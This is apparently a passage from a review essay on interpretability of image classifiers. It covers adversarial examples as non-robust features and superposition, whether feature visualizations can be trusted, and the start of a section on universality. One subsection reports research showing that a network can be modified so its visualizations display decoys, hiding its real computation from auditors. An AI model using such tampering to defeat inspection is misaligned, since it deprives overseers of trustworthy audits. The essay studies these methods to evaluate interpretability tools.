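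The Circuits researchers described networks in terms of curves, fur and snouts. An adversarial attack can make a network label a photograph of a dog "frog" while leaving every curve and snout in place. Either the attack exploits a fault in the network, or the network never relied on curves and snouts as heavily as the descriptions suggest. Ilyas and colleagues had already argued for the second explanation ten months before the Circuits thread began. In their view, a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They added that techniques for making explanations look natural hide some of the patterns a network uses, citing among other works a 2017 article on feature visualization that Olah co-wrote. If they are right, neurons with readable meanings might be real but play only a minor part in the computation.

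### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

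*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) explores the linear case, which shows why faint patterns are vulnerable to attack. Suppose f measures how much of one fixed pattern an image contains, and images vary along this pattern with a standard deviation of σ. Scaling f to variance 1 means dividing by σ, so an attack of size ε can shift it by ε/σ. Take two patterns that both have a usefulness of 0.3, and set ε to 0.25. If σ is 5, the attack removes 0.05 and leaves 0.25, so the feature is robust. If σ is 0.5, the attack removes 0.5 and leaves −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong class. Both patterns predict the label equally well without an attack, so the ordinary training objective does not favor the robust one.

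### Training on images with the wrong labels

To show that photographs really contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets and tested the resulting networks on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The first set was meant to contain only robust features. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. For each training image, they took another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original image. They gave the new image the original's label. They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the process with the features of an ordinary network.

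| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, no attack | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original images with adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third network became considerably more robust without training on any attacks, so the data must be partly responsible for vulnerability. It was still far less robust than the network that supplied its features.

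In their second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a targeted attack on every training image and then changed its label to the target, so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every dog image was perturbed slightly towards "frog" and labelled "frog".

Networks trained on the random version classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and networks trained on the next-class version classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The next-class results are the stronger evidence because a network that had learned from visible shapes would label dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The correct answers must therefore come largely from what the perturbations added.

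### Replies in Distill

Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised a published discussion of the paper, with six comments and the original team's answers. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each independently replicated the wrong-label experiment.

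Goh suspected that the perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% after training on the random-label images, so leakage explains at least part of that result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet subset, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. On the next-class images, the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't undermine this stronger version of the experiment.

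Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that fool one network but don't transfer to others. New networks could learn nothing useful from them. Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset without non-robust features, on which networks still became vulnerable if some labels were wrong and the networks overfitted. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this. They had meant to claim only that fixing faults in a model will not eliminate adversarial vulnerability, not that every adversarial example comes from useful features or that the dataset alone causes the vulnerability.

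Eric Wallace raised a different difficulty in his comment. He trained networks on another network's mistakes, and on its answers for images from an unrelated dataset, and these networks also did well on the real test set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new networks were learning the first one's features, which was their point. They gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so mislabels a horse in a field, from which a new network could learn the same association. This is a fair answer, but people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels shows that a feature is useful, not that it is invisible to people.

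People may be able to recognize some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance. This weakens the claim that the patterns are invisible to people but doesn't refute it, because guessing a machine's answer from a short list is easier than seeing what the machine responds to.

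### Fragile curve detectors

The curve detectors have a version of the same problem, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift their responses by several standard deviations. The Circuits group found this by varying only the curves' orientation and curvature. It called the detectors "fragile and non-robust" and reported that the fault was general across families of neurons, starting with the Gabor family in conv2d1, the second layer. An attacker free to alter every pixel could presumably shift the responses much further.

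These neurons are therefore both readable and fragile, which counts against a simple division between neurons that track things people can name and neurons that track invisible patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible explanation, which is that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur as part of larger, recognisable ones. An attacker could then change the small patterns along a curve without changing the curve itself. As evidence, the paper reports that attacks designed against robust networks transfer to other networks better than attacks designed against ordinary ones. Presumably an attack on a robust network has to change the larger patterns, which also changes the small ones within them.

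The curve study proposed attacking individual neurons, especially in early vision. A researcher could trace the attack's effect through the whole circuit back to the pixels, or isolate the important part of the circuit and study that. The group hoped this might suggest ways to make neurons more robust, or even to protect whole models. The group also asked whether combing, the curve detectors' response to small perpendicular lines, persists in robust networks.

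Nobody appears to have published either study. Later researchers have mostly attacked a classifier's final answer and then looked at what changed inside. In the Distill discussion, Engstrom and colleagues compared how far an attack can move a layer's output with the usual distance between the outputs for two random images. The same ratio would work for one neuron. For a curve detector in mixed3b, a researcher could also calculate how much each neuron in mixed3a contributed to the change, as the Circuits group did for ordinary photographs.

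### Overlapping directions as a weakness

Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, could let small changes to an input add up. In a toy network without superposition, the readout of feature 1 depends on feature 1 alone, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, e, −e, e, …), where e is a small overlap, so an attacker can shift the readout slightly through each of the other features. Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much adversarial vulnerability superposition explains in practice.

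The pentagon from the previous section, with five features in two dimensions, can show how an attack works. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. Suppose each feature is evidence for one class, and the network outputs the class with the highest readout.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Readout before | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.57** | 0.53 |
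| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.55** |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.22 |

The attacker changes the answer from class 1 to class 2 without changing the evidence for either class, which still favours class 1. Feature 3 overlaps with class 2 and points away from class 1, so raising it by 0.04 raises the readout for class 2 and lowers the readout for class 1. Lowering feature 5 by the same amount has a matching effect. Together the two changes shift the gap between the classes by 0.09, more than the original gap of 0.07. If each feature had its own dimension, the readouts would equal the evidence and these changes would not affect classes 1 and 2.

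Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for networks like this one. To push the answer from class j to class k, the attacker should change each feature i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction that stores the feature and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions that read out the two classes. For an attack from class 1 to class 2 in the pentagon, the five values are −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes go to the two features with no bearing on the choice.

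Stevinson and colleagues then trained networks with up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which does not use the formula. The resulting attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

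### From toy networks to image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and whether adversarial training affects superposition. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability rose too, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the two networks they compared in detail, the one trained normally had about twice as much interference between features as the one trained adversarially.

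In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition directly. They took existing versions of the network, one ordinary and the others trained against attacks of increasing strength, and trained sparse autoencoders on each. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition and had no other hypothesis for it. (Their description gives the last stage 2,048 channels, as in the larger ResNet50. A ResNet18 has 512, so something in the account of the set-up is wrong.)

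Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct however much the features overlap. Fewer dimensions could even mean more interference. When Stevinson and colleagues used stronger weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, the effective number of dimensions in an image classifier fell from 29 to 6, and attacks on it followed the pattern of interference much more closely. The autoencoder's error is therefore an uncertain measure of superposition.

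Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder features during an attack. In the last stage, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect an increase whether an attack works by nudging many features or by filling an image with faint patterns from another class.

Stevinson and colleagues gained more control over image classifiers by changing the width of the layer just before the class scores. The directions for CIFAR-10's ten classes must overlap heavily in two dimensions but need hardly overlap in ten. The researchers used these directions alone to predict how an attack, such as one from "truck" to "car", would affect the scores of the other eight classes, then compared the prediction with the attack's real effect. The last column of the table shows accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it.

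| Dimensions before the class scores | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

The correlations are good evidence that attacks exploit interference when there is a lot of it. Stevinson and colleagues use the accuracies to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of narrowing the network. But the same accuracies also limit how much superposition can explain, because removing most of the overlap in this layer barely improved robustness. Attacks on the widest network must have used some other weakness, which could be superposition in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it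 is necessary.

### The argument for superposition as the main cause

Gorton and Lewis claim only that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples, but they take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause. The stronger claim depends on four premises.

1. Image classifiers store more features than they have dimensions, so many of the directions overlap.
2. Where directions overlap, small changes to several features can add up to a large change in the readout of another.
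3. Changes to pixels that people don't notice are enough to produce those small changes in features.
4. Attacks on real classifiers succeed mainly in this way.

The first premise is well established. A ResNet18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers using autoencoders have also found many more features in other layers. The second premise follows from arithmetic, as the pentagon example shows.

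The third premise holds in the toy networks by construction, because their inputs are the features themselves and the attacker can adjust each one directly. In a photograph, the attacker can change only pixels, but the premise is still plausible because a barely visible change greatly altered the responses of the fragile curve detectors.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Its best support is the correlation of 0.89 from a network with an artificially narrow layer, but the correlation falls to 0.16 when the layer has as many units as there are classes. Without this premise, the argument still implies that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples, but doesn't show how large a cause it is.

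### Dataset patterns, interference or both

An adversarial example designed for one network often fools others. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this is odd if adversarial examples are ordinary bugs, because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Dataset patterns and interference could each explain why the same example fools several networks.

If non-robust features are patterns in the data, attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks of five designs on the next-class images. The better a design learned from these images, the more often the original attacks fooled networks of that design.

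If attacks exploit interference, they transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how alike the arrangements were in their toy networks by changing the correlations in the data. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the features were independent and each network arranged them differently, compared with 33% when features came in correlated pairs and 98% when the correlations fixed the whole arrangement. Natural images are full of correlations, so attacks should transfer between ordinary classifiers on this account too, and the fact that they do isn't enough to decide between the accounts.

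The wrong-label experiment is more informative. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from attacks because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the pentagon, this explanation works when the labels are random. Averaged over all the starting classes, an attack towards class 2 raises feature 2 more than any other, so a new network would learn roughly the right association. The explanation fails when the label is always the next class. An attack from class 1 to class 2 raises feature 3 more than feature 2, and the image still contains its original evidence for class 1, so the new network would learn mostly wrong associations. But real networks reached 43.7% accuracy on this version. They have many more features and layers than the pentagon, so the pentagon doesn't refute the explanation, but the result is harder to explain by interference alone than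 by dataset patterns.

Explaining adversarial examples by patterns in the dataset also has a problem. In experiments, networks that learned without labels did almost as well with robust features as with complete images, but they could hardly use non-robust features. This would be surprising if non-robust features were as general a property of photographs as shapes are.

Most likely, both mechanisms operate, and some attacks use one more than the other. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly separates attacks that manipulate brittle but predictive features from attacks that don't, and proposes using an ensemble of networks to tell them apart.

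An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the arrangement of the classes while keeping the data fixed. Researchers would train pairs of classifiers on the same photographs, each with a two-dimensional layer just before the class scores. They would fix the ten class directions in advance, evenly spaced around a circle, using the same class order for both networks in some pairs and different orders in others. If the attacks exploit dataset patterns, they should transfer equally well in both kinds of pair. If they exploit interference, transfer should collapse when the orders differ. A partial fall would give a rough idea of how much each contributes, at least in the last layer. A classifier with such a narrow layer can still be accurate, as a ResNet50 with one reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 in the study by Stevinson and colleagues.

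### Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

Both explanations imply that adversarial training should make a network easier to understand, either because the network stops using faint patterns or because its features overlap less.

Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network's last hidden layer responded much as it did to a given photograph. The result resembled the photograph when the network was robust but not when it was ordinary, even though the layer's responses matched about as closely in both cases. The robust network evidently retains more of the information that people see in an image.

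Style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another by matching a network's activations, provides similar evidence. It usually fails with ResNet classifiers, but in the Distill discussion, Reiichiro Nakano showed that it works with a robust ResNet. It had always worked with VGG, an older network. Engstrom and colleagues found that VGG's first few layers are almost as robust as the robust ResNet's, even though VGG's final answers are easy to attack. The robustness of particular layers therefore seems to matter more for style transfer than the robustness of the whole classifier.

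Gorton and Lewis treat it as established that neurons in robust networks correspond more closely to concepts people understand, and their autoencoders reconstructed those networks' activations better. But a smaller reconstruction error doesn't make the features more meaningful. A direct test would have judges count the polysemantic neurons in an ordinary and a robust version of the same classifier, without knowing which was which.

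Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. Both explanations would predict a drop, since the network loses either useful patterns or room for features. Because adversarial training produces a different network, studying that network can't explain what an ordinary classifier already in use does with the faint patterns that robust training removes. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that nobody can pursue faithful, readable explanations separately from the way a model is trained.

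## Feature visualization: whether optimised images can be trusted

Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image much as an adversarial attack does, but to make a chosen neuron respond strongly. Researchers treat the resulting image as a picture of what the neuron detects. The Circuits group used such images throughout its work on InceptionV1. But the procedure can also produce patterns that people can't interpret, so other researchers have tested whether the images are a good guide to how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

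### From noise to a picture

The standard method comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). It starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly to increase a neuron's activation. Most images in the article took 2,560 steps.

For example, while the output of the 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges is above zero, brightening a pixel in the right column by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, brightening one in the left column subtracts 0.1, and changing the middle column has no effect. Each step of the search therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right until the image is a vertical edge. For a neuron several layers deep, the best direction changes as the image changes, so the search needs many small steps.

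The full objective is

x* = argmax E[a(τ(x))] − λ R(x)

Here a is the neuron's activation, usually averaged over all positions in the grid. τ is a small random shift, rotation or rescaling, and E is the average over such changes. R measures how unlike a natural image x is, and λ sets the weight given to R.

Without τ and R, the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples and traces them partly to pooling and similar steps, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers have to constrain the image to make it readable, and each constraint adds an assumption.

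| Constraint | Assumption | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step | Fine detail is mostly noise | Weakens real edges too |
| Shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step | What the neuron detects survives small movements | Can hide a real sensitivity to exact position |
| Build the image from waves, scaled so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy | Neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere | Unclear whether it only speeds up the search or also changes the result |
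| Have a trained image generator draw the picture | The generator can draw whatever the neuron detects | Hard to separate the generator's contribution from the neuron's |

A row of six pixels illustrates the first drawback. Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbours. It is 5 for alternating pixels (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and only 1 for a sharp edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it discourages noise. But it is 0.2 for an even ramp from 0 to 1, so it also favours a blurred edge over a sharp one.

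A single optimised image can mislead even when it looks clear. For one neuron in mixed4a, the image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and one photograph that activated it showed a spoon of similar colour and texture. However, rewarding differences could also add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

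### A causal link and a variable name

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an optimised image "establishes a causal link", because the procedure adds everything in it to make the neuron fire more. Photographs alone can't establish this link, because a neuron that responds to photographs of dog heads might detect the whole head, only the snout, or a kind of fur found only on heads. In the June 2020 talk, Olah used an optimised image to decide between these possibilities for neuron 4b:409. The image combined snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggested that the neuron detects the whole head.

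Olah also made a more modest claim for the images. The group often used them as "variable names" for neurons, because a small picture of a dog head is easier to remember and more informative than "4b:409".

Neither claim makes the image a complete account of the neuron. *Feature Visualization* warns that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Olah and colleagues used it as one of seven arguments for curve detectors. They also paired optimised images with photographs, which show how a neuron behaves in practice and whether anything else activates it. They accepted that even all seven arguments could miss a rare second trigger.

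The causal claim is true in the narrow sense that the finished image makes the neuron fire. But it overstates the neuron's influence on the image, because the constraints also shape it. The claim also doesn't establish whether people can learn anything about the neuron's usual behaviour by looking at the image.

### Optimised images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images help people predict what activates a neuron, and how they compare with natural photographs. Participants saw reference images that activated one InceptionV1 neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly. These were either optimised images or ImageNet photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the neuron strongly, so guessing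 would give 50% accuracy.

| References shown | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

People scored close to chance without any references, so the optimised images did help. Photographs, included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants' correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that the 2017 article singled out as interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

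Photographs had an advantage in this test because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are meant to predict how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but the test couldn't measure the benefit that Olah and colleagues had claimed. Someone who mistakes an eye detector for a dog-face detector will still pick the right photograph, because dog faces have eyes.

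Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues addressed this with a follow-up experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. For example, someone who knows that a neuron detects eyes should pick the copy with visible eyes.

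People who saw no references were right 60% of the time. With optimised images they were right 67% or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and with photographs or other aids 66% to 67%. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63% accuracy. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

These results provide no evidence that people learn more about causes from optimised images than from photographs. They don't show that both kinds of image are equally good either, because the margins of error were about four percentage points and the task was hard for other reasons. In some trials the two copies activated the neuron almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

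### Deeper networks and larger ones

Researchers developed the 2017 method mainly on InceptionV1, and it works less well on deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) found that the method's images for a vision transformer contained much more fine detail than photographs do, and that adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

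An alternative method, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). MACO fixes each magnitude at its average across ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

Fel and colleagues gave 174 people the task with covered photographs, using three networks. People did better with MACO's images than with those from the 2017 method, which did not help significantly more than having no images. The test covered only output neurons, which each represent a named class, so it may overstate how much MACO helps with neurons deeper inside the network. Fel and colleagues also found that removing MACO's random crops and added noise raised the score for the target class from about 5 to nearly 12, but made the images less like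 photographs.

A better visualization method might not matter much if newer networks had neurons that were easier to understand. It was reasonable to hope they would, since a larger network can give more features a neuron of their own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and training sets of about one million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

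With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None was clearly easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs also helped people more than optimised images wherever the study compared them. This was true even for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, although its optimised images were more helpful than an ordinary ResNet-50's. The researchers didn't use optimised images for the transformers because they knew of no method they trusted, so the finding about transformers is based only on photographs.

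The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. For two networks, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a neuron more than 99% of photographs do, so the earlier score of 82% applies only to a tiny and unusual part of a neuron's behaviour.

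### Images that can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations display almost anything. They exploited the fact that optimised images look very different from photographs. A small classifier could tell the two apart with 99.5% accuracy, even when it saw images from partway through the optimisation. They built this classifier into InceptionV1 and used its output E, which is 0 for photographs and 1 for optimised images, to switch between two neurons:

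A = ReLU(F − kE) + ReLU(D − k(1 − E))

F is the original neuron, D is a decoy and k is a very large number. If F is 5, D is 3 and k is 1,000, then A is 5 for a photograph and 3 for an optimised image. The network therefore processes photographs as before, but anyone who visualizes A sees the decoy's picture, which in one case was the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

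Their second method needed no classifier. Optimised images activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

This is a serious problem for an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. It matters less for the Circuits work, because nobody had tampered with InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for similar effects in unmodified networks. They optimised an image for each of InceptionV1's classes and compared its activations with those of photographs from the same class. In the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for an optimised crocodile image were no more similar to those for crocodile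 photographs than the activations for photographs of flowers or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They concluded that networks process optimised images largely along different paths from photographs. But early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and any stylised picture would differ from photographs in those features. The processing of a crocodile drawing might differ just as much, but the study did not include drawings as a comparison.

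They also found that 156 of ResNet-50's channels, 0.69% of the total, never activate for any image in the ImageNet training set, yet their visualizations look as meaningful as any others. A meaningful-looking visualization therefore doesn't prove that a channel ever activates on real images. InceptionV1 has no such channels, so this problem does not affect the Circuits group's catalogue.

### What a maximum can prove

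Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an optimised image can guarantee. In their formal version, a person knows the highest and lowest values of a function f and the inputs that produce them, and must predict f for a new input. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Their main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that f is a neural network.

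Two functions can have identical visualizations and still differ on other inputs. For x between 0 and 1, f(x) = x rises steadily, while g(x) = ReLU(100x − 99) stays at 0 until x reaches 0.99 and then climbs to 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations could be identical. But at x = 0.99, f is 0.99 and g is 0, so any prediction of that value from the shared visualizations must be wrong by at least 0.495 for one of the functions.

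The proof covers the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but not useful predictions, which people in the experiments did make. A similar objection applies to photographs, because no finite set of examples determines what an arbitrary function does elsewhere. The theorem is a good argument against relying on pictures alone, which Olah and colleagues had also advised against. A neuron's weights, by contrast, do in principle determine its response to every input.

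Feature visualizations may still be more reliable for some neurons than for others. Geirhos and colleagues found that people understood a neuron better when the gradient changed direction less over the first steps of optimisation. The correlation was modest, and they called the evidence "very preliminary".

### Six vision transformers

All these experiments tested individual neurons, many of which are polysemantic, so other units might be easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features instead and also found a flaw in the older test.

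Researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating references to work out what the neuron did not detect. This advantage differs in size between networks, so it can change their ranking. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was further above its mid-range baseline. The comparison between optimised images and photographs is less affected by this flaw, because photographs also did better than optimised images in trials without weakly activating references.

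Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks. In one, people clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The study analysed 13,400 of the more than 15,000 responses it collected about six transformers. Two of the transformers had learned from class labels, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from captions or from images alone and serve as a base for many applications.

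| Model | Learned from | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the model of the same size trained with labels. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features worst and agreed on them least. Judging a visualization by how clear it looks can therefore be misleading.

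Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish that, and all six correlations they report between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The clearest predictor of a high interpretability score was locality, meaning that a feature was active in a small part of the image. The study can't show how useful optimised images are, because participants saw each one alongside nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active.

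### A distribution instead of a maximum

A neuron's maximum is a single extreme point, and much of the evidence against feature visualization comes from the gap between that point and ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues propose to explain a feature with a whole distribution of images. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to natural images while its average activation reaches a chosen level. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

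q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Suppose a feature has only three levels of activation:

| Activation | Share of natural images | Share in q with β = 1 | Share in q with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1% | 48.7% | 97.4% |

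With β at 1, the sample includes both moderate and strong activations. As β grows, the sample narrows towards extreme cases. In practice, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, and steer each stage towards a higher activation.

They tested this on 100 features from a version of DINOv3. Without knowing which method had produced which images, raters scored them from 1 to 4 on how clearly they conveyed a shared meaning. The four human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that searches for text prompts.

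The ratings measure clarity, not whether people could predict the feature's activation. They also leave out photographs, the baseline that had outperformed optimised images since 2020. The diffusion model may supply much of what makes the pictures look meaningful, which was already a problem with earlier image generators. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural. The faint patterns behind adversarial examples could be such evidence. The method should be given the same tests as its predecessors, preferably with photographs that activate the feature only moderately.

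### Why text has no simple counterpart

Feature visualization requires an input that can change by tiny amounts. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image, but tokens come from a fixed list with no values in between. A language model converts each token into a vector, so a program can follow the gradient of a neuron's activation through the space of these vectors. But it usually ends at a point that matches no token, such as one halfway between "dog" and "Tuesday", and moving to the nearest real token can lose the activation gained.

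Trying every phrase is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ phrases of ten tokens. A program can use gradients to suggest substitutions and then test them, but the resulting phrases are often gibberish, much like the noise in images optimised without constraints.

Researchers who study language models therefore rely mainly on real text. They run a large collection of documents through the model and read the passages where a neuron or feature is active, preferably including those where it is only weakly active. They can also calculate which next tokens a feature makes more likely. To cover many features, they have a language model write a description of each one from its passages, then test how well a model can use that description to predict activations on new text. This test resembles the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, with a model in place of the human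 participants.

Zhou and colleagues consider vision harder than language because images have no discrete units like words to which a researcher can attach a feature's meaning. In text, as in photographs, it is hard to tell which of several things that occur together a feature responds to. But text is easy to edit, so a researcher who suspects that a feature responds to the word "bank" and not to the subject of money can replace that word and run the model again.

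## Universality: whether different networks learn the same features

Most of what the Circuits group learned came from one network. Those findings help explain other networks only to the extent that universality, the third of Olah and colleagues' claims, is true.

The strong form of universality holds that all capable vision networks learn the same features and connect them in the same way. Researchers could then compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for every model. Olah came close to this view in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he said that even networks with different designs are "literally learning the same weights". The weak form holds that a few features in the earliest layers recur because any network trained on photographs needs them, while the rest vary. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would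 have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

### Activations, features and circuits

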